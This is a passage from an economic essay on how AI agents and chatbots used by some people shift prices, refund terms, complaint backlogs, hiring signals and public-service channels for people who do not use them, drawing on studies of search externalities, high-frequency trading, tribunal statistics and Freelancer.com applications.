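Shoppers without agents always pay somewhat more than shoppers with them, but much less than they would if nobody had an agent. This is agentic inequality without relative disempowerment. In *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015), a survey of markets where only some customers are "savvy", the economist Mark Armstrong calls such a benefit a search externality. Where the benefit is large, it counts against the premise that nothing compensates people without agents.

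How much protection people without agents get depends on the market. In Varian's model, with five shops instead of two and half of all shoppers using agents, the average price is about $33 with an agent and $47 without. More competition raises prices for people without agents here, because each shop is less likely to be the cheapest and so more often charges its walk-in customers a high price, though those customers still pay less than $60 on average.

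The protection disappears if shops can charge the two groups different prices. A shop that recognises agents could offer them the kettle for a little over $20 and keep the displayed price at $60. Haggling can have the same effect. The tyre shop that matched a lower price for the newspaper columnist's agents did so by email, so the next customer could not know about the discount. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents should have to identify themselves to websites. That would help websites distinguish real customers from touts, but it would also let shops identify which visitors are comparing prices.

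In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (2002), Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee estimated that the spread of the internet cut the price of term life insurance in the United States by 8% to 15% in the 1990s. Prices did not fall in the same way for types of insurance that price comparison websites left out. Price differences between similar buyers grew at first, then shrank as more people went online. The study measured average prices for groups of similar buyers, so it doesn't show how much of the saving reached people who stayed offline.

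### When other customers pay for the bargains

Armstrong calls the opposite effect a ripoff externality. It occurs when less careful customers pay for the good deals that careful customers get, typically through an extra charge that careful customers know how to avoid.

In another invented example, a phone company charges $120 extra to customers who forget to switch after the first year. If half of them forget, the charge brings in an average of $60 per customer, and competition for new customers forces the company to lower its starting price by $60. Customers who switch on time therefore pay $60 less than their service costs to provide, and customers who forget pay $60 more.

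Then agents start switching contracts for people, and only 20% of customers still forget. The company now collects an average of $24 per customer from the charge, so the discount shrinks to $24. Customers who still forget pay the $120 charge and get only the $24 discount, so they pay $96 more than their service costs. They are relatively disempowered, because they behave as before but are $36 worse off now that other people have agents. People who always remembered to switch also lose $36. All the gains go to people who used to forget and now have agents to switch for them, who are each $84 better off.

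A single call like the ones Bob Lindsey's agent made about his subscriptions costs other customers nothing, but if a million agents make such calls, a company that relied on customers forgetting may have to raise its starting prices. This is the same kind of aggregate harm as at the clinic, except that people bear it through their bills rather than in a visible queue. The harm depends on competition, because a company with few rivals would have kept the $60 as profit rather than giving it back in discounts. Agents would then mostly reduce that profit, and customers who still forget might pay no more than before.

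### When agents use a refund right more often

Shikko Nijland, chief executive of the consultancy Innopay, expects something similar to happen to consumer rights. In a piece published by Ifrim (2026), he argues that lawmakers and companies designed refunds, free trials and cooling-off periods on the assumption that most people would rarely bother to use them. An agent could use them routinely, for example by booking several flights, watching the prices, and cancelling and rebooking each time a fare fell.

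Suppose an airline lets every passenger cancel for a refund, and each cancellation costs the airline $100 and is worth $100 to the passenger. If passengers cancel 10% of tickets, the airline adds $10 to every fare to cover the cost. Now suppose half the passengers get agents that cancel 50% of their tickets, while the other half still cancel 10%. The average rises to 30%, so the airline has to add $30 to every fare. Passengers without agents pay that $30 for a right that still returns only $10 to them on average, so they lose $20 per ticket, while agent users get back $50 and gain $20.

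| Passengers with agents | Added to every fare | Average gain with an agent | Average loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | – | $0 |
| 10% | $14 | $36 | $4 |
| 50% | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| 90% | $46 | $4 | $36 |
| 100% | $50 | $0 | – |

At first, agents are worth a lot to the few people who have them and cost everyone else little. When nine in ten passengers have one, agent users gain almost nothing and the rest pay $36 a ticket for not having one. Once everyone has an agent, each passenger pays $50 for refunds worth $50. If the cancellations also leave seats empty, everyone may be worse off than before.

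A real airline would probably not keep adding the cost to every ticket. Nijland expects refundable fares to become more expensive and non-refundable ones more common. A passenger without an agent could then avoid the surcharge by buying a non-refundable ticket. On average she would be no worse off than at the start, when she paid $10 for a refund right worth $10. But she would lose the fare if she fell ill. To protect herself against that, she would have to buy the same refundable ticket as the agent users, with a surcharge approaching $50. Airlines could also limit rebooking or ban agents.

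Shops have already made refunds less generous. Americans returned goods worth $890 billion in 2024, and two thirds of US retailers introduced return fees within a year, according to industry figures that Nijland cites. Some large retailers cut the time allowed for returns from 60 days to 30. Between 5% and 8% of customers made 35% to 45% of all returns, very roughly ten times as many per person as other customers. The stricter rules affect all customers, including those who rarely return anything.

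These changes came before many people had agents, and retailers had other reasons for them, including fraud, which accounted for an estimated 9% of returns. The changes show that a small group of heavy users can alter the terms for everyone, so agents plausibly could too. How soon that might happen is unclear, and Nijland says there is no universal tipping point. Meanwhile, agents help some people use rights they had always paid for but never used, as Megan Roszak's did with her returns.

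### Speed races on stock exchanges

People have traded alongside automated rivals on stock exchanges for more than two decades. When several traders want the same shares at the same price, the exchange usually serves whoever's request arrived first, so faster traders have an advantage. Fast traders also affect the price that slower investors pay.

Trading firms continually offer to buy a company's shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, is most of what it costs an ordinary investor to trade immediately. Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.02. The firm's program races to withdraw the offer before other firms' programs can accept it. If one of them accepts in time, the first firm loses 2p a share. Firms set wider spreads to cover such losses, so investors who never take part in these races help pay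 for the losses. The airline in the refund example recovers its costs in the same way.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records from 2015. Most trading data cover only successful requests, but these records also included failed ones, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won. The operator of a booking site could use its own logs the same way to measure how often agents beat people to an appointment.

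They found about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most commonly lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half of the smallest amount by which a share price can change. Across the whole market, the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of everything they traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share trading worldwide, and that ending the races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%.

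Other research suggests that investors are still better off with automated trading than without it. The New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its price quotes in 2003, which made trading by computer easier. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this change to test the effect of automated trading in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), and found that it narrowed spreads, especially for the shares of large companies. Programs could update their offers faster than people could, so their owners needed a smaller margin to protect against losses when news moved prices.

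Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan studied the effect of fast trading on small investors in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013). In 2012 Canadian regulators introduced fees based on how many messages a firm sent to the exchange. Fast trading firms sent fewer messages, spreads widened, and small investors, whom limits on automated traders might have been expected to help, paid more to trade.

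These findings are consistent because they compare today's market with different alternatives. An investor without a fast program pays less than she would if nobody had one, so she has probably not suffered relative disempowerment as defined here. But she pays more than she would in a market with automated trading and no races, which Budish and others think exchanges could achieve by matching orders in batches.

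### How far shops resemble stock exchanges

In consumer markets, as in share trading, automation can impose small costs on many people. If agents' cancellations or refund claims cost a company money, it can recover the money from all its customers, and each may lose so little that nobody complains. Automation may also lower prices for people who don't use it. Both effects occurred in share trading, so finding one in a consumer market doesn't rule out the other.

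An investor who is too slow to get a share at £10.00 on an exchange can buy an identical one a moment later for a penny or two more, whereas a patient who misses the month's last appointment can't get another by paying a little extra. The narrower spreads are therefore a hopeful sign for people buying kettles or insurance, but they provide little evidence about access to clinic appointments and driving tests.

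Spreads narrowed because trading firms competed for investors' business. Shops that compete for customers have a similar reason to pass on savings, but a town's only dentist doesn't. Small investors who have no trading program of their own also trade through brokers, who in many countries have a legal duty to seek good terms for them. Most shoppers without an AI agent have no such help and must find the best price themselves.

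Wins may also be less concentrated among consumers who use agents than in share trading, where six firms won most of the races and kept the profits. These consumers mostly get their agents from a few large companies, and two people with the same free agent have no speed advantage over each other. If hundreds of Muse users want the same restaurant table, Meta's software may in effect decide who gets it. Meta could also earn more from some outcomes than others, since it plans to take a cut of transactions.

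Exchanges publish their prices, and a small investor can buy at those prices whether or not she has a trading program. But online shops can show different prices to different visitors, or offer private discounts to customers whose agents ask for them. Varian's informed shoppers protect the others only if everyone can buy at the price the shop sets to attract the informed ones. People without agents therefore have more to gain from other people's agents in a supermarket with marked prices than in a market where every buyer gets a personal quote.

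## Complaints, appeals and job applications written with AI

Writing a complaint used to take most people an evening, and many never got round to it. Now a chatbot can draft one in seconds. Ombudsmen, courts and employers still have to read what they receive, so as AI leads people to send more, someone who writes without it may wait longer for an answer or find that a careful letter no longer stands out.

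A chatbot is enough for most complaints, appeals and job applications. The user describes the problem, pastes the draft into an email and sends it. An agent helps more when a dispute needs chasing for months or when one person wants to send many letters. Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide* that a resident could now use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to every application. Because a free chatbot can handle the ordinary cases, fewer people are at a disadvantage here than in a race for appointments, though older people are again more likely to be among them.

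### What the effort of writing used to do

Complaints used to take time and research, which filtered some of them out, as TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* observes. The effort discouraged people with frivolous complaints, but also people with good complaints who found writing difficult.

In an invented example, customers of a phone company each want £100 back, and their chances of getting it are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A customer complains only if the refund she can expect on average is worth more than the trouble of writing. Someone who writes easily might put that trouble at £30, someone who struggles with official letters at £80, and someone with a chatbot at £1.

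| Trouble of writing | Complaints per 100 customers | Average chance of success | Refunds per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| £30 | 70 | 65% | 46 |
| £1 | 99 | 50% | 50 |

When 100 people who write easily get chatbots, the company has 29 more complaints to read but pays only four or five more refunds. When 100 people who struggle with writing get them, it has 79 more complaints and pays 32 more refunds. The old filter therefore sorted people by how well they could write as well as by how good their claims were. How much good a chatbot does depends on who gets it. This assumes that the company still judges each claim correctly when it has far more to read.

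A well-written letter used to suggest that the writer had gone to some trouble and so probably had a serious grievance. Now that AI can write such letters, readers can no longer infer this, even when the writer did make the effort.

### How long letters delay short ones

Suppose a complaints office has 1,000 staff hours a month and receives 500 complaints that take two hours each, so it just keeps up. Then 200 of the people complaining start to use chatbots, and their longer letters take four hours each. The 300 short letters still take 600 hours, but the 200 long ones now take 800, so the office needs 1,400 hours a month, 400 more than it has.

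If staff take letters in the order they arrive, the backlog grows by 400 hours of work every month. After six months, about 860 letters are waiting, more than 500 of them short, and a new letter waits almost two and a half months before anyone opens it. A woman who sends one page waits as long as a man who sends twenty, although her page still takes only two hours to deal with.

This is relative disempowerment. It is also aggregate harm, because one long letter delays the people behind it by only about an hour and a half, and the longer delays come from many such letters together. The delay can do lasting damage to someone who needed a refund for rent, even if she eventually gets it.

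When complaints are easier to write, people may send more of them as well as longer ones. If another 100 long letters arrive each month, the office needs 1,800 hours. It could protect people who write briefly by reading the short letters first. With 200 long letters, it would then answer all 300 short ones and half of the long ones. But some letters are long because the case is complicated, and the people who sent them could wait indefinitely.

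### How much longer complaints have become

The British evidence on length comes mostly from people who read complaints for a living but haven't published counts. Deborah Evans, who runs Lawyers in Local Government, an association of 5,600 council lawyers, told The Guardian that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knows of was 200 pages. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, said that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Media Drum World, a news agency that retold the story, quotes both.

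The change councils describe is probably real, since people in many other offices describe it too. But councils recognise AI letters partly by their length, so they may overlook the short ones and overestimate how long AI letters are on average. The longest letters are also the easiest to remember.

South Africa's National Financial Ombud settles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Its head, Reana Steyn, said in March 2026 that people who used to send a paragraph or two now send 150 or even 200 pages, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*. Many of the complaints cite court cases that don't exist, and her staff only find that out by looking them up. The companies also use AI to reply, which gives her staff more to read.

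The ombud's cases took 115 days on average in 2024, but that figure is too old to show whether AI has slowed it down since. About 5% of its complaints come from people over 85, which would be about 1,800 of the nearly 36,000 received between March and December 2024. Few people of that age use AI, so most of them would be waiting while the ombud works through long letters that others wrote with AI.

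### How much of the growth is due to AI

Official counts show more cases at some British institutions than before, but don't record who used AI. Workers brought 14,000 individual claims to employment tribunals between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The tribunals closed 6,100 such cases, 6% fewer, and 70,000 were still open at the end of June, up 51%.

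Slower work by the tribunals explains part of that backlog. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* gives figures from the insurer ARAG for the year to March 2026. New cases rose by 36% to 52,840, and closed cases fell by almost 13% to 27,379. The backlog therefore grew by about 25,500 cases, compared with about 7,400 if both numbers had stayed at the previous year's level. The rise in new cases accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference, and the fall in closed cases accounts for the rest. AI may have contributed to both, since a rambling claim takes longer to decide, but the figures can't show how much. By April the average case took 59.6 weeks, nearly three months longer than a year before.

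Trends in other tribunals suggest that AI is at most one cause among several. Benefits appeals rose by 55% to 46,000, while immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21%, although people can use a chatbot for either kind. The number of appeals also depends on how many decisions officials make, and the earlier surge in asylum appeals came from the Home Office working through its old cases.

Claimants won 60% of benefit hearings in April to June 2026, the same as a year before. This is only weak evidence that the additional appeals are as good as the old ones, because the average case had taken 37 weeks and people had lodged many of these appeals before the sharpest growth. A fall in the success rate over the next year would support the worry that easier writing brings in weak claims, but if the rate holds, many of the new appellants probably had good cases.

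Anyone in Britain can request information from public bodies under freedom of information laws, and a rise in these requests can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI when it has other causes. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, linked the record numbers of requests received by central government to the rise of AI. But requests to The National Archives more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025 as the Ministry of Defence transferred millions of old service records to it, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026).

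Central government received 10% fewer requests in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, again largely because of The National Archives. Requests to all the other bodies together rose by about 1%. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak two years earlier. Its audit committee's minutes record more appeals that look AI-generated and make inaccurate technical claims, so AI may have changed the work there more than it has changed the number of requests.

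For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints, and found a broad rise in complaints. He calls the evidence that AI contributed "circumstantial and anecdotal" but would be surprised if it had played no part, since chatbots readily explain where to complain and offer to draft the complaint. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed whether AI contributed.

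Offices that handle complaints could start by estimating how much of the text they receive is AI-assisted, using the method that Liang and colleagues applied to American financial complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the AI-assisted share of those complaints reached 15.3% by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and rose little in the following year. Such a share wouldn't show how many of the people using AI would otherwise not have complained, so an office could also ask new complainants whether they had ever complained before and whether they would have complained this time without AI.

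### Limits, forms and machine sorting

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information requests in most of the UK, responded in May 2026 with *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). The guidance itself, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, tells authorities that using AI to write a request, or misquoting the law in it, does not make the request invalid. Authorities may consider refusing requests that repeat one another, aim only to disrupt, or form part of a mass campaign. The ICO also offers wording that authorities can put on their websites to ask people for short, clear requests, which usually get quicker and more accurate answers.

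People who use AI to write requests for information from public authorities don't always benefit. An authority normally has 20 working days to answer, but the count restarts if it has to ask what the person meant, according to *New ICO guidance* (2026) by mySociety, the charity that runs the request website WhatDoTheyKnow. Someone who writes one plain question by hand may therefore get an answer sooner than someone whose chatbot asks for everything a council holds on a subject.

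Some ombudsmen have begun to limit the length of complaints or the attachments people can add to an online form, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. If a limit cut the time each long letter takes in the invented office from four hours to three, the monthly shortfall would drop from 400 hours to 200. The limit would hurt people with complicated cases, such as a daughter with six years of records about her father's care. It might also hurt people without AI more than those who use it to write long complaints, because a chatbot can cut twenty pages to one in seconds, while someone without one who finds writing hard has to decide alone what to leave out.

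Another option is a form with set questions, which could help people who don't know how to begin a letter. It would also make everyone state what they want, which many AI letters fail to do, according to Jim Moore, an employee relations specialist quoted by Media Drum World. But someone whose case fits none of the questions would do worse with the form than with a blank page. If the form exists only online, it also shuts out people who write on paper, even though their letters didn't cause the problem.

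Offices can also use AI. The ICO suggests using it to sort requests and find documents, and some British councils already use it to summarise papers and draft replies. If software halved the time that long letters take, the office in the example would again have 1,000 hours of work a month, and short letters would no longer be delayed. But a summary may leave out a crucial fact, and a hurried official may not read the original.

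England's local government ombudsman, LGSCO, has tried a more cautious use of AI, a website chatbot that told people whether the ombudsman could probably investigate their complaint. People could complain anyway, and a person would then review the case. Such advice could reduce unnecessary work like handling complaints from people who haven't yet complained to the public body itself. Haines's *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* reports that the ombudsman for Wales gets such complaints, and that its legal director blames AI tools for wrong information about what the office can do. That office took a record 3,500 complaints in a year, 10% more than before, and staff now have to queue new cases. Even so, its average investigation had become shorter, at 53 weeks.

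Some responses help people who write by hand or never write at all. The staff of one Scottish MP stopped answering automated mass emails to concentrate on individual constituents' problems. The Welsh ombudsman can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and in October 2025 she was considering one into damp and disrepair in social housing. If it led landlords to repair their buildings, tenants without a chatbot would benefit as much as neighbours who had used one to write long complaints.

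*Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the charity mySociety, argues that offices should more often use complaints to fix problems for everybody rather than one person at a time. The charity's own website publishes every request, so fewer people need to ask the same question. But these remedies also take staff time, and an office with a growing backlog has little to spare.

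### People who could never afford a lawyer

The founder of a British technology company told The Guardian that "everyone's got a free lawyer now." A former employee had taken the company to a tribunal over his dismissal, and the founder, who insists the process was fair, expected to spend £30,000 on lawyers before the hearing. A worker who had lost a job and couldn't spend that much might think free legal help was overdue. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* advises agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that a clearer complaint also helps the agency.

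Ailie Murray, an employment partner at the law firm Travers Smith, says in City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal* that AI produces arguments that don't apply to the employee's situation and sometimes damage the case. But lawyers who act for employers see the bad examples, and have less reason to notice a letter that led to a quick and fair settlement.

The best evidence on results comes from American financial complaints. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024 to find out whether AI helped people get relief from the company. People choose whether to use AI, and the researchers found signs that those who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use it. A simple comparison of people with and without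 AI would therefore mislead, and could make AI look useless even if it helped.

To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects people's chance of relief only by changing whether they use AI. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), which means about seven of every hundred people who used AI got relief they would otherwise have missed. They also ran three online experiments, with 1,010 participants in total, to test the finding and its mechanism.

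The estimate assumes that the instrument has no other effect, and data can rarely show whether that is true. The relief may also have been modest. According to figures in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), companies historically answered only 2.6% of such complaints with money and 31.8% with some other action, so an increase of 6.9 points can hardly have been mostly payments.

Still, this is good evidence that AI can narrow a gap, since the people who used it seem to have been those who most needed help. But the gain could shrink if their letters worked partly because they stood out. Once nearly all letters are clear and firm, a company may stop treating clarity as a sign of a customer who won't give up. People who still write clumsily could then do worse than they did before AI, because their letters would look weaker by comparison. The study did not measure whether that happened.

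### When software decides the complaint

A system that decides complaints could be unfair to people who write without AI if it responds to style as well as facts. Priest tested this with real American complaints. Two OpenAI models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. Three AI systems then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

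Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better. In the main test, on 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for it, the share who got money never differed by more than half a percentage point between styles. Changes to the relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, mattered 49 to 387 times as much as style. This is reassuring for people who write plainly but have their facts in order.

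Decisions about individuals were less consistent. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, mostly because of chance differences in wording or in how the system ran. This could give people with AI an advantage over someone who writes a single version by hand, because they could try ten versions on a similar model and send the one that wins.

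The study is a limited guide to real letters. An AI model's imitation of a poor or elderly person's writing may be tidier than what such a person would write. Two other AI models checked the rewrites, and one found that 3.3% had changed a fact that could matter, while the other found 11.7%. Because AI produced every style, the experiment could not show how a letter written without AI fares against an AI draft.

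### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers have long read a cover letter partly as a sign of effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such a sign can work. If writing a good application is easier for able people, only they will find it worth the trouble, and employers can use it to pick them out. The sign stops working once everyone can produce a good application with no effort.

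In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for small jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the particular job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on each application.

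Before ChatGPT, tailoring an application took effort and was a sign that the worker would finish the job, so employers valued it. Making an application one standard deviation better tailored improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After ChatGPT's release, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted which of the workers they hired would complete the job. Among applicants who used the job website's own AI writing tool, those who spent the least time tended to send the better-tailored applications.

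People also applied for more jobs. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, and an application's chance of success fell by 55%. A worker with an average success rate now has to send more than twice as many applications to get the same amount of work. This takes little extra time with the AI tool, which comes with memberships of at least $10 a month, but someone writing without it has to spend more than twice as long on applications.

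To estimate who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tend to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth the higher wage.

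Those percentages come from a simulation and don't count who got work after 2022. Some employers surely still learn something from an application. The lowest bidder's share of jobs fell from 24% to 16%, when one might expect it to rise if employers had simply turned to price. But there were also twice as many bidders, which made any one of them less likely to win. The market is also unusual because the jobs are tiny and employers rarely meet workers, whereas a firm that interviews its candidates has other ways to judge them.

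The study doesn't compare workers who used AI with workers who didn't, so it can't show that people without AI lost more. An able applicant loses the chance to stand out whether or not she uses AI. An able coder with poor English may still be better off, because her writing used to count against her.

The effect on applicants depends largely on what employers and lenders look at instead of the writing. Employers on Freelancer.com can see ratings from past jobs, which newcomers don't have. Visible characteristics such as these explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated, so an employer who relied on them would turn away newcomers and learn little about applicants' ability. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar problem in online lending. Loan applications written with ChatGPT look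 better but give lenders less useful information, and lenders who adjust to this rely more on hard information. A borrower with a short credit history could once make up for it with a convincing account of her plans, and she may lose that chance even if she never used AI.

### Models that prefer AI prose

Many employers receive more applications than they can read, so they let software make the first selection. Laurito and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) found that language models tend to choose text written by AI, and Xu and colleagues found that hiring models tend to choose text they generated themselves. If employers use such models, an applicant who writes her own letter could lose to an equally good applicant who used a chatbot.

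A slight preference for AI-written text can matter a good deal when few people are selected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, their merit is spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, and half of them used AI. Software shortlists the top 100 but scores AI-written applications four points too high. An applicant then needs 88 points of merit with AI and 92 without it. The shortlist contains 60 people who used AI and 40 who didn't, so AI users are 1.5 times as likely as the others to be shortlisted.

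Applicants who write without AI can restore their chances by using it too, and once everybody does, the shortlist is the same as if nobody had. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what people must pay to get past software that favours AI-written applications. The tax is small for someone with a free chatbot. But if models favour their own writing in particular, applicants would also have to guess which model the employer uses, and people with several subscriptions could prepare a version with each model.

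Software may prefer a chatbot's text because it describes an applicant's experience more clearly than she would, and a human reader might prefer it for the same reason. To distinguish this from bias, researchers have to hold the content fixed and compare the software's choices with people's. Employers could rewrite every application in one plain style before the software reads it. When Priest tried this on complaints, it removed about nine tenths of one system's education and class gaps but reversed two of the gaps in another, so an employer would have to test the method on its own software first.

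## When the phone line, the counter and the paper form disappear

Someone without an AI agent can still write a complaint herself and send it. She loses more if the office stops accepting letters, because then she can't get an answer however careful or patient she is. AI agents are too new to have led many offices to do this. But phone lines, counters and paper forms have been disappearing for two decades as people moved to the internet, and researchers have measured some of what the people who still used them lost.

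### How a channel closes

A human channel is a way to deal with an institution through a person, by phone, at a counter or on paper. Much of its cost stays about the same however many people use it. Suppose a council's phone line costs £100,000 a year for the room, the software and the minimum staff it needs to open, plus £3 for each call. Residents make 50,000 calls a year until the council opens a website.

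| Share of calls that move online | Calls left | Cost per call | Total cost of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | £5 | £250,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | £7 | £175,000 |
| 80% | 10,000 | £13 | £130,000 |
| 95% | 2,500 | £43 | £107,500 |

The total cost of running the line falls at every step, but the cost per call rises. A manager who compares £43 a call with a few pence for a visit to the website will want to shorten the line's hours, and later to close it. The people who made the last 2,500 calls are as able as before, but they lose the line because everybody else stopped needing it.

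This is another aggregate harm. When the phone line still gets 10,000 calls, one more resident going online raises the cost of each remaining call by only about a tenth of a penny.

Shorter hours also lead some callers who can't get through to give up. The number of calls then falls again, and the council may mistake this for a fall in demand. Poor publicity has the same effect. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) finds that companies and public bodies are gradually cutting the alternatives to going online, and that they advertise some of the remaining ones only on the internet.

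The council in the example could keep its phone line open out of its savings, since it now spends less than half of what it used to. It could also share a line with other councils. If ten councils with 2,500 calls each ran a single line, a call would cost £7 again. Or it could charge people to use the phone line, as some energy companies have in effect done with paper bills. Utility Week reported a £40 discount for customers who gave up paper bills, so those who still need them pay £40 more.

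Institutions often close a counter to push people online, rather than waiting for them to switch. No benefits office could have gone online in 1990, when almost nobody had the internet at home. Other people's access makes the closure possible, so losing the counter is still relative disempowerment, even when the office closes it to save money.

### Radical monopoly and collective traps

The philosopher Ivan Illich described a more extreme version, which he called a radical monopoly, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). In an ordinary monopoly, one company sells all the soft drinks, but a thirsty person can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one type of product becomes so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it, however many companies sell it. His main example was the car. Once most people drive, shops and jobs move too far away to reach on foot, so people without cars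 can get to fewer of them even though they can walk as far as before.

By Illich's definition, competition between Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would not prevent AI agents from becoming a radical monopoly. If nobody could book a doctor without an agent, having ten agents to choose from would not help someone who didn't want to use one. But Illich doesn't offer a way to measure how much that person loses, and he gives little weight to what drivers gained from cars.

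Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than a thousand American college students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using the apps. Their paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first circulated in 2023, reports that users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would normally conclude that the apps made those students better off by about that much.

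The researchers then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to give up the app together. On average, TikTok users would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to quit, and Instagram users would have paid $10. Students without accounts would have paid $67 to get the others off TikTok and $39 to get them off Instagram. Most active TikTok users would have preferred that nobody used the app, but they kept using it because being the only one without it was worse.

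A student who feels left out of a joke on TikTok suffers a different loss from someone who has no way to report a change of address, so the sums don't measure the size of the harm from agents. But researchers could use the same method to study agents, by asking patients with and without one what they would pay for a clinic to take no bookings from agents at all.

The study also shows a weakness in the experiment suggested earlier, in which researchers give agents to half of a group of volunteers. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who quits social media for a trial. Her friends still use it so much that they rarely meet in person, so she stays as isolated as before, and the trial records no benefit from quitting. Similarly, a trial that gives agents to a few hundred people would measure the advantage of having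 one, but not the effect of losing phone lines that close only when millions of people have agents.

Making a product cheaper doesn't always help in such a market. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (2019) analyzes price cuts on products whose spread hurts people who don't buy them. Buyers gain from the lower price, non-buyers lose because more people buy, and the net effect can be positive or negative. Making an AI agent free cuts its price to zero, so it could greatly benefit the people who take it up and still leave the others worse off.

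### Benefits offices

Britain put its main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, online by default in the 2010s. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Full Service Survey* (2018) found that 98% of claimants had claimed online, but only 54% had managed to register without help. The survey covered only people who had made a claim, so it missed anyone who gave up. Adams's *Report Finds Digital Exclusion is Still a Huge Issue in Scotland* cites an older survey of 1,200 visitors to Scottish advice bureaux, in which 64% of those claiming benefits needed help to apply online. People go to an advice bureau because they need help, so that figure is probably too high for claimants in general.

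Claimants also have to stay online after the claim succeeds. Vantage Point describes a man it calls Sean, whose phone company suspended his account after he fell behind with his bill. He could not open the online journal where the benefits office sends messages, so he missed a compulsory meeting and the office sanctioned him. Many others lose their connection for a few days at a time. Digital Poverty Alliance's *Zero Rating* reports that 55% of respondents in a survey of people in digital poverty ran out of mobile data often or occasionally.

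The government restored some human help. In 2017 it stopped charging for calls to the Universal Credit helpline, which had cost up to 55p a minute. From 2019 it paid Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, to help people make their first claim. In 2022 it stopped funding the face-to-face help but kept the phone and webchat service.

People who can't get through on their own often turn to charities for help. Citizens Advice Scotland told the Scottish Parliament in *Tackling digital exclusion* (2024) that its advisers spend a growing share of their time helping people with the technology they need to deal with their problems, which leaves less time for advice. Charities are also short of staff. AdviceUK, a network of independent advice services, reports in *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) that half of the organisations that replied to its 2026 survey had turned clients away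 in the past year for lack of capacity. Part of what the benefits office saves therefore becomes a cost to others, including these charities.

Unlike the British figures, which show only that people had difficulty, two American studies show how many lost money. In 2007 Indiana began replacing local caseworkers with a call centre and online applications run by IBM, and the change reached about two thirds of the state's counties. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compared the counties that had changed with those that had not. A year after the change, 15% fewer people were getting food assistance, 24% fewer were getting cash welfare, and 4% fewer were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Among people already on the programmes, the needier ones were more likely to drop out. Indiana cancelled the contract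 in 2009 and brought back local caseworkers alongside the new system.

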